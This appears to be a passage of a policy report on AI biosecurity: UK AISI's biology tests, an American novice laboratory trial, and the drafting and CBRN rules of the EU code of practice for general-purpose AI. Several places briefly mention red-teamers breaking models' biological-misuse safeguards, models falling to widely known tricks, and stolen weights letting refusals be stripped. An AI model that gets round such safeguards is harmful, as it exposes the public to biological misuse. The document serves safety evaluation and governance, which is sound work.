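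AISI's leaders also include several people from AI companies and security agencies. AISI's website lists Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some British officials have gone on to influence policy elsewhere, including by helping to draft the EU's code of practice.

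### Question-and-answer tests

The institute published its first biological results in May 2024. It put more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology to five leading models, and several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training (AISI, 2024). Experts had written the questions privately, which reduced the chance that the models had seen the answers in their training data. The institute identified the models only by colours such as red and purple. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders could not tell whether they were the companies' latest versions.

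Good answers to exam questions do not show that a model would help anyone in practice, so the institute moved on to harder tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of them. By then the institute had tested more than 30 systems released between 2022 and October 2025.

The knowledge tests in that report are two sets of open-ended questions, each with more than 280 questions. PhD holders and equivalent professionals scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. In biology, the best model in 2022 scored about 40 per cent below the experts. By 2025 the best model scored about 60 per cent above them, or a score of roughly 61 per cent.

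Another set of questions covered troubleshooting, meaning advice on why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83 per cent. In mid-2025 models also beat experts for the first time on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. Other AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says checking the reliability of such markers is still "a significant focus".

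In the institute's tests, models did less well at designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. They had become good at finding the necessary information online but struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

### Writing a protocol

The report's best-known number comes from a study in which the institute asked non-experts to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus from its genetic material. One group could use frontier models and the other only the internet. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at the low end.

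Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply a success rate of about 34 per cent in the other group, or 3.4 times as high. If 40 per cent had succeeded, it would imply about 76 per cent, less than twice as high. "Almost five times" is accurate only if very few people succeeded with the internet alone. The institute's report gives neither the groups' success rates nor their sizes, so readers can't calculate the real figure.

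The non-experts did not carry out the protocols. The institute scores model-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. Researchers then tried a selection of protocols in a laboratory to check that the scoring was sound. *Transformer* wrote that the institute had tested the non-experts' improvement "in a real-world wet lab", which goes further than the institute's own account.

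The institute's report mentions some evidence about physical work, from internal studies in which novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help. Those who used the chatbot more were more likely to succeed. The institute published no numbers for these studies and did not mention a comparison group, so some of the novices might have succeeded without a chatbot. The heavier users may also have been more determined.

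### The American trial of novices

Two months later, in February 2026, an American team published the Active Site trial, the most thorough public test so far of whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier laboratory studies were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a pilot too small to produce a statistically significant result.

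Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

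The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Among the individual tasks, the clearest sign that chatbots helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. The chatbot group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

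The researchers later ran two analyses to look for smaller effects. They pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Chatbots seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but there is no clear evidence that they helped people finish.

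The trial had two known funders with opposing interests in the result, the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for DNA screening. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the trial's design. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so they could not easily have adjusted the result to suit either funder.

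### How both results can be true

A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), helps connect the British and American results. In it, novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, all on a computer. They were 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots as with the internet alone, and with chatbots they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison.

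| | Institute's protocol study | Zhang | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What novices did** | Wrote laboratory instructions | Biology tasks on a computer | Laboratory work |
| **Comparison** | Frontier models against the internet alone | Chatbots against the internet alone | Chatbots and the internet against the internet alone |
| **Main result** | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% against 6.6% finished, a ratio of 0.79 |
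| **Confidence interval** | 2.8 to 7.9 | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Chatbots helped a great deal with the two tasks that produce text or data, and much less, if at all, with the one that requires laboratory work. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests the same explanation, that a feasible protocol helps only someone who can carry it out. The skills needed include keeping cells free of contamination and recognising when they look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the American trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, probably because videos show how to do something.

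Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result leaves little room for an effect as large as the one in the protocol study. If chatbots had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 25 per cent of the chatbot group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four.

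The institute found that models struggled to complete plasmid designs, and in the American trial chatbots likewise often gave people wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. The institute also found that models could give expert advice on laboratory photographs, but 40 per cent of the chatbot group in the American trial never uploaded an image. In Zhang's study, chatbots on their own often did better than novices using them. Novices don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust, so a model's scores when tested alone overstate how much it helps them.

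The studies seem to conflict on whether heavier chatbot use improves results. The institute found that it did, while Hong and colleagues found no reliable connection in the cell-growing task. However, their estimate was slightly positive and very uncertain, so the institute's finding could still be right. Settling the question would require the institute's numbers.

Neither side has settled how dangerous current models are. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. They also warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and users are both improving. Their participants used models from mid-2025, and the institute's report covers nothing released after October 2025.

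### Where the findings went

Companies are the institute's most immediate audience, because they can act on a result before a model reaches the public. The institute measures models against the companies' own risk thresholds as well as its own tests, and it tries to break the companies' safeguards. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a system released six months later. The institute credits the improvement to the companies' extra layers of protection. Its reports of weaknesses may have encouraged companies to add those layers, but it has not published an example of a biological finding that led a company to delay a release or change a model.

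Ministers receive the results through private briefings. Hogarth's joint reporting line gave the Taskforce access to the Prime Minister from the start, and Leung now serves as both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's technology chief. Few outside bodies in any of the three jurisdictions have a comparable route to a head of government. But neither the progress reports nor the Trends Report identifies a ministerial decision that followed from a biological test. Just before the 2023 summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies, some of it based on previously classified information. It is unclear how much the Taskforce contributed to the paper.

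The public gets the least detail. The Trends Report combines results from many models without naming them, and the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the comparison with PhD-level experts as a headline finding. Journalists had to interpret an odds ratio without the figures behind it, so it's not surprising that people remember the result as "almost five times".

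### Secrecy, goodwill and the power to stop a release

The institute withholds details of its high-risk tests to avoid helping anyone misuse AI. That is a good reason to withhold the tasks and the model's answers, but not the number of participants or the success rates. Hong and colleagues studied an equally sensitive subject and published these figures after a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its research on laboratory tasks. Until it does, other scientists cannot check its most widely quoted biological claim.

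Leaving out the models' names is harder to judge. The institute says its report describes trends and is not meant to compare developers. Companies may also be more willing to provide unreleased models if the press cannot link them to bad results. But without names, customers, investors and other governments cannot tell which company has the weakest protection against biological misuse. The institute found that some recent systems failed against simple, widely known tricks, while others took experts many hours to break.

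A more basic weakness is that the institute depends on the goodwill of AI companies. The Taskforce argued in 2023 that testing needed a neutral third party, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". The institute now does this testing, but the companies decide when it can test a model and how much access it gets. They have some reasons to cooperate, since the institute finds flaws for them at no charge and its approval is useful to them. Those reasons are weakest when a company is hurrying to release a model and expects an unwelcome result. Most leading developers are American, so a long review in Washington could also keep them from sharing unreleased models with allies.

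The institute cannot block a release, so a company in Britain could release a model even after an alarming biological result. In May 2024 Hogarth defended the lack of legislation, arguing that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation", and said the institute's job was to give policymakers evidence. A tester that cannot punish companies may also get more open cooperation, as accident investigators often do. However, accident investigators can usually compel evidence, and a regulator can act on their findings.

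The institute accepts that nobody can protect every capable model forever, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly. But it argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay widespread misuse, giving governments time to prepare other defences. According to outside data in the Trends Report, freely available models were between four and eight months behind the best private ones, which is a short time for a government to prepare.

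## Who wrote the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice explains how AI companies can meet duties that are already law, whereas companies voluntarily let the British institute test their models. Thirteen unpaid experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office organised the work. Roughly a thousand people could comment on the drafts. Model developers could also discuss the drafts with the experts in separate workshops, and most of the argument about who influenced the code is about that extra access.

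### Why the Commission opened the process

EU product laws usually leave technical details to European standards bodies. Standards take years to write, but the rules on general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, twelve months after the AI Act came into force. Lawmakers chose a code of practice as a faster substitute, as Laura Caroli explains in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

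The Act sets few rules for writing a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office could invite model providers to take part, and civil society, industry and academics could support the process. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre in Brussels (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), points out that no EU law governs the drafting of such codes, so the Commission had wide discretion.

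The Commission at first seemed to want a small group to write the code. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* described reports that it would leave the drafting to AI companies and a consulting firm. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped draft the AI Act, then wrote to object. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared that the Commission's plan to start with providers alone would let them "define concrete practices on their own terms".

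Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*, reported the reply on 11 July, and the call came out on 30 July. The pressure very probably changed the procedure, because the reported plan drew a specific objection and was replaced within weeks. It is less clear how much the MEPs contributed. NGOs had raised the same fear, and Bertuzzi understood that the call might appear within a week, so officials may have been preparing it before the letter became public.

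### Who could take part

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different applicants. Every organisation had to be on the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. Model providers and other businesses had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups needed a physical presence there, a direct interest in the code and evidence that they represented a wider group. Academics, independent experts and expert organisations could come from anywhere if they had relevant knowledge. The academics and independent experts took part in their own names.

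An American biosecurity think tank could therefore have applied as an expert organisation. A DNA synthesis company would have had more difficulty, because it would have had to show a direct link between its business and a code written for AI developers.

The European Commission reported nearly 1,000 attendees at the first plenary, held online on 30 September 2024 (*The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a note for the European Parliament, cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting. According to CSIS, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the first plenary, industry 21 per cent and model providers 4 per cent. Civil society groups, rightsholders (copyright owners) and all others made up at most about a tenth.

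None of these figures has a separate category for biosecurity. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 with the German group LobbyControl, gives the most detailed account of the participants. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. The report names AI companies, human rights groups, a writers' association and AI policy organisations, but no biosecurity body or synthesis company. This is weak evidence that none took part, because the report focused on technology companies and named only a few of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office approved.

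The Commission's website links to a list of participating organisations, but a biosecurity specialist who joined as an individual would not be on it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

Observers could also have contributed specialist knowledge of biology. The AI Office invited other governments' AI safety institutes to observe, and observers could send written comments on the drafts. Britain's institute was already testing models for chemical and biological risks, so it was well placed to comment, but there is no public record of whether it did.

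### The people who wrote the safety rules

The AI Office divided the plenary into four working groups. Four chairs and vice-chairs led the group on transparency and copyright, and nine people led the three groups on systemic risk. The table summarises the biographies that the European Commission (2024) published when it appointed them.

| Working group | Chair or vice-chair | Background |
|---|---|---|
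| **Risk identification and assessment** | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Researcher in AI for science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Marta Ziosi | Researcher on standards for advanced AI, University of Oxford; earlier work on algorithmic bias |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Systems designer; helped to build UK AISI's technical research team; formerly at DeepMind |
| **Technical risk mitigation** | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Machine learning researcher, Université de Montréal; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour |
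| | Daniel Privitera | Head of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin; lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student in AI, University of Cambridge; co-founded UK AISI as a government adviser |
| **Internal risk management and governance** | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Technology policy fellow, Stanford University; MEP from 2009 to 2019 |
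| | Markus Anderljung | Researcher on AI regulation; formerly seconded to the UK Cabinet Office |
| | Anka Reuel | Doctoral student in computer science, Stanford University; works on technical AI governance |

None of the nine biographies mentions a career in biosecurity. Samwald comes closest, but he studies AI that helps medicine and research. The biographies are only a few sentences long and may omit earlier work on biological risk. Still, the AI Office evidently did not require any of the drafters to specialise in biosecurity. It did choose two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, to work on copyright.

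Ties to the British government were much more common. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up UK AISI, Anderljung had worked in the Cabinet Office, and Bengio had sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor. These four could bring direct knowledge of how a government tests AI models. Zacherl's work at the institute included evaluations of autonomous systems, which are a different subject from biology.

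The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, independence and ability to run a large consultation, and also considered nationality and gender. Candidates had to declare their interests and have none, financial or otherwise, that could affect their impartiality. The AI Office said it "might" publish these declarations. The work was unpaid and took time every week for months, which probably favoured people with a university post, a fellowship or a non-profit employer willing to let them do it.

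Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential MEPs had questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders. The thirteen leaders came from institutions in several countries, including the United States, Canada and Britain, so the concern about international expertise did not prove serious.

### From one draft to the next

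The AI Office began with a public consultation, which closed on 18 September 2024 and drew almost 430 submissions. The chairs were to base the first draft on these. For the list of systemic risks, though, the AI Office told the working group to start from the Office's own proposal. According to CSIS, the Act already hinted at much of the list. Biological weapons may therefore have been on it before any participant asked for them.

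The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Each was followed by roughly the same steps:

1. The working groups met online to discuss the draft.
2. Participants sent written comments, usually within two or three weeks.
3. The chairs and vice-chairs met model providers in a separate workshop.
4. The chairs reported back to the plenary and to representatives of the member states, then rewrote the text.

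People on both sides complained about the speed. Participants had two weeks, until 28 November, to comment on the first draft. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) asked for comments by 30 March, 19 days after publication. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a draft before they had seen it. The third draft was nearly a month late and arrived without warning. A large company could assign several people to read it, while a small charity often had one or two for the whole process. The industry association CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, also called the process "rushed" in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024).

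The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A summary can have some influence, because a chair with hundreds of comments to read may never see a point that the summary leaves out.

All three contractors had ties to model providers. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the providers. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI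 Office. Nobody has shown that a contractor distorted a summary.

### The provider workshops

The AI Office had announced the separate workshops for model providers in its call, because providers were the code's main addressees. It held the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. By late March 2025 the fourth was due. The invited companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and European developers such as Mistral AI. Fifteen, nearly half, were American.

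Everyone else had to rely on the working groups and plenaries. Participants submitted questions in advance through the app Slido, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants without a speaking slot could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. "The only option is reacting through emojis," said Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group that took part.

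| | Comment on drafts | Speak in working groups | Meet the drafters separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model providers** | In writing | By the same rules as others | A workshop in each round, starting before the first draft |
| **Civil society groups** | In writing | With an approved slot, or by a question that won enough votes | One workshop, after the third draft |
| **Academics and individual experts** | In writing | With an approved slot, or by a question that won enough votes | None reported |
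| **Member states** | Through the AI Board, their joint body | Not their main channel | Meetings between the chairs and a subgroup of the AI Board |

Caroli predicted in 2024 that the frankest exchanges would happen in the provider workshops, and that the other groups might matter less as a result. Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but a company that could question the chairs directly had less need for Slido votes.

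When the investigation came out, the Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that everyone had an equal chance to take part and had used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His statement is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which had promised the providers a channel that nobody else had.

The Commission could have better defended the arrangement by pointing out that developers know whether a proposed test is feasible, how long it takes and what it costs, and that the drafters needed this information to write rules companies could follow. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

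That argument does not justify keeping the discussions from the other participants. The AI Office had promised to be open about them, for example by giving minutes to the whole plenary, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received any. Without minutes, a biosecurity specialist could not have known about, or replied to, a company's claim that a biological test was impractical.

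Private access may have increased towards the end of the drafting. Participants sent their last comments on 30 March and the Commission published the final text on 10 July, with no public draft in between. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece from June, alleges that leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Torchio and Goodger also report that experts in the working groups noticed a "distinct lack of transparency" in the final months, starting around the third draft.

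The chairs responded to some of the earlier criticism. With the third draft, they announced additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Van der Geest was unimpressed by the civil society workshop because the organisers had told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Companies mostly argued that the drafts went further than the Act. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". CCIA objected that the chairs had revived ideas that lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory assessment by outside evaluators. Complaints continued after the chairs made concessions. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that several lobby groups criticised the third draft. In April, European digital associations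 asked for a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025).

The best evidence that companies influenced the text concerns discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs divided risks into systemic ones, which companies had to address, and additional ones, which they only had to consider. They listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as systemic. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in separate papers to member states to ask for it to become optional, and it was optional in the third draft.

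The request was specific and the change came after it, which meets most of the test for strong evidence. But the chairs may have had their own reason for the change, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker AI systems can also discriminate. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or worked from a common source, such as a trade association's paper.

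In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who had taken over the file, campaigners protested that the chairs had made protections for fundamental rights and children voluntary. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports a similar letter from seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act. The chairs then dropped the two categories, so the final version changed more than participants at the civil society workshop had been led to expect. The final appendix on risks includes fundamental rights, although Torchio and Goodger would still like it to name discrimination.

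Companies had mixed results elsewhere. The chairs weakened the copyright rules between the second and third drafts, which writers and publishers resented. They removed whistleblower protections from the final text but kept external evaluation of models, which CCIA had opposed. An anonymous non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The campaigners describe no lobbying on the code's treatment of CBRN weapons, and neither side seems to have wanted those risks treated as optional.

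Companies had some bargaining power because signing was voluntary. One civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" if they refused to sign. The Commission also had some power, since it could write binding common rules if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and it did not sign.

### Pressure from Washington and the last months

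The US government took the companies' side. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill" the technology. That month President Trump threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, which confirmed receiving the letter. Bloomberg reported that the Mission called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

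The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May for the code. No source shows that the American letter caused the delay, and the Commission may have needed the time to deal with comments on an unpopular third draft. The Commission did not grant the pause. In July, after European chief executives had also asked for one, it said the Act's legal deadlines would stand.

The Commission's priorities had also changed. Marcelin and Apraxine describe a Commission trying to turn its predecessor's law into detailed rules while promising businesses simpler ones. Virkkunen had said in February that the code would not create "any extra burden". Some of the concessions that campaigners attribute to lobbying may have come from officials who already agreed with the companies, and the published drafts do not show which explanation is correct.

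Benifei, who had objected to the closed process a year earlier, was fairly satisfied with the result. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, he and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but thought the code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" the drafting, but warn that the concessions and declining transparency risked undermining the code's purpose. They thank Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, two groups critical of the process, for contributing to their brief.

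Most participants had no chance to comment on the final wording. In its closing message, the AI Office thanked participants for their feedback and told them that the code had come out that day. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, published the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

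## The code's rules on CBRN risk, from first draft to enforcement

EU lawmakers had named CBRN risks in the AI Act before work on the code began, so the drafters had little reason to debate whether the code should cover biology. They had to decide how companies should test models for biological danger, how much risk to accept, and what to report.

### What the AI Act requires

CBRN risks appear in recital 110 of the Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties. Lawmakers listed CBRN among the dangers that international discussions had already identified, and referred to the ways AI could lower barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons.

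Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The article doesn't mention biology, so whether it covers biological risk depends on how the Act defines systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact, for example on public health or security, and be able to spread at scale. Uplift therefore matters in European law too, because a chatbot that gave a novice help that a virology textbook could not might qualify, while one that only repeated the textbook probably would not.

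The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. Some existing models exceed the Act's threshold, and CSET gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. Few companies can afford training on this scale, and the European Commission expects the safety rules to concern only a small number of providers. Most biological design tools, including Evo 2, fall below the threshold.

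### How the definition changed

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) described the CBRN entry as "dual-use science risks" that could enable attacks through the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons. Five weeks later, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced the reference to dual-use science with an example, "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors", and noted that the entry did not affect legitimate research.

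The final definition, in the safety chapter of July 2025, is broader. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers accidents as well as attacks, and the release and distribution of dangerous materials as well as weapons. It also covers models that significantly increase the harm an attacker could do. This last addition matters most for biology because it includes trained microbiologists who use a model to make a pathogen more harmful, whereas the criterion of lowering barriers mainly concerns novices.

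The barriers-to-entry wording closely follows recital 110, so the drafters could have written it without an outside proposal. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and some may have asked for accidents or greater harm to be included. But participants commented through a form, so a published letter that matched the change would show only that its author wanted it.

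The final list no longer includes the note protecting research, but the chapter's opening principles contain a related idea. In them, signatories recognise that better safety methods should reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This would benefit academic scientists and companies that sell models to them, though the drafters credited neither group.

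### How the rules changed

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separates the main commitments from the detailed measures. The table compares the rules relevant to biological risk in all four versions of the code.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | "Best-in-class" evaluations | State-of-the-art evaluations, with numerical targets | State-of-the-art evaluations, without the targets | At least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing |
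| **Outside evaluators** | Sufficient independent testing before release, for example by the AI Office | External assessment, with more room for providers to opt out | Independent assessment before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Independent evaluation, with two exemptions |
| **Risk tiers** | At least one tier that is intolerable without safeguards | At least one unacceptable tier, on a scale comparable across companies where possible | Providers set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached |
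| **Safeguards** | Changes to the model, protections around it, or tools for others | Six kinds to consider | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Appropriate and robust against attack, with eight examples |
| **Protection from theft** | In proportion to the risk | RAND's security level 3 | At least level 3 or equivalent | A goal that the provider sets, covering non-state attackers and insiders |
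| **Open-weight models** | No theft protection for published weights; several open questions | Closed release first, as one option; some targets set at zero | Theft protection only for unreleased weights | No theft protection once weights are public, or if a more capable open model exists |

The second draft is the most useful version for tracing influence, because the drafters explained their changes in boxes after each part. They wrote that they had specified a level of protection because people had asked for more concrete security rules. They took that level from RAND, whose report on protecting model weights ranks defences from 1 to 5. Security matters for biological risk because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals. The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of useful guidance. But the safety chapter still defines a non-state attacker as roughly ten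 experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which resembles RAND's own description of such a group. RAND therefore has the clearest claim of any outside organisation to have influenced the chapter, although it influenced the security rules and not the definition of biological risk.

The boxes also explain a change that helped the companies. In the first draft, providers had to describe when a release would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office. In response to feedback, the drafters made clear in the second draft that no such input was necessary and that companies only had to disclose whether they had it. Credit from a drafter is the second-strongest grade of evidence, but here the drafters credited unnamed respondents, most likely AI companies.

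The numerical targets lasted less than three months. The second draft called for 80 per cent of a company's tests for the highest tier of risk to be state-of-the-art, and for other people to reproduce half of them. It also called for engineers to spend 75 per cent as many hours trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as went into the company's largest non-safety project. The drafters had invited comments on these figures, and dropped them all in favour of stricter reporting. The change is consistent with Meta's complaint about the second draft, but many others could have objected to such targets. A company could have met the first target with many fashionable but uninformative tests. The target for engineers' hours was a bigger loss, because it would have made half-hearted testing harder.

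Elsewhere, the code became stricter for companies. The first draft would have let a company proceed with a model that was too risky if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. The second draft removed that option, and the final text lets a signatory proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Outside evaluation also became harder to avoid. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, thought the third draft was considerably weaker than the first, but welcomed its tighter limits on opting out. The drafters kept outside assessment despite CCIA's objections. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), a digital rights group, campaigners objected that outside assessment covered only risks that the provider had identified itself. This is a serious gap for discrimination or privacy, but not for biology, because every signatory must identify CBRN as a risk.

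### What a provider has to do: an invented example

If a company training a chatbot model realises that the training will take more than 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release, it must finish its Safety and Security Framework. It then has five working days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Larkfield must first identify Osprey's risks. These must include CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the code requires every signatory to consider. Larkfield must then write scenarios for each risk. In one CBRN scenario, a person with little training asks Osprey why their experiments keep failing. In another, a microbiologist uses it to make a known pathogen more dangerous.

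Next, Larkfield models the threat by working out the steps from each scenario to harm and where Osprey would make a difference. It has to use evidence from beyond its own model, such as published research, past incidents and interviews with experts. It would find that novices in the Active Site trial were no more likely to finish laboratory work with chatbots than without them. It might conclude that hands-on skill is the main obstacle in the first scenario and a much smaller one in the second.

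During training, Larkfield runs quick automated tests at points it chose in advance. Before release it needs a full evaluation, which could include question sets, attempts to make the model misbehave, and an uplift study. Its engineers must try to bring out Osprey's full abilities, so that refusals don't hide them in the results. Suppose 30 per cent of novices using Osprey write a feasible laboratory plan, compared with 15 per cent of those using only the internet.

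Larkfield must also bring in independent evaluators. Kris Yotam's wiki, in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, places this duty in Appendix 3.5. Larkfield may skip them if Osprey is as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it looked early and found no one qualified. The second exemption could matter for biology, since few people can judge both virology and AI.

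Larkfield then compares the results with its risk tiers. The code requires measurable tiers for CBRN, though a company can use other criteria for some other risks. Suppose a model enters Larkfield's second tier when novices using it are 1.5 times as likely as the internet group to write a feasible plan, and its third tier when experts can do something that was previously beyond them. Osprey doubles the novices' chances, so it is in the second tier. Larkfield must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, and estimate when it will have a model in the third tier.

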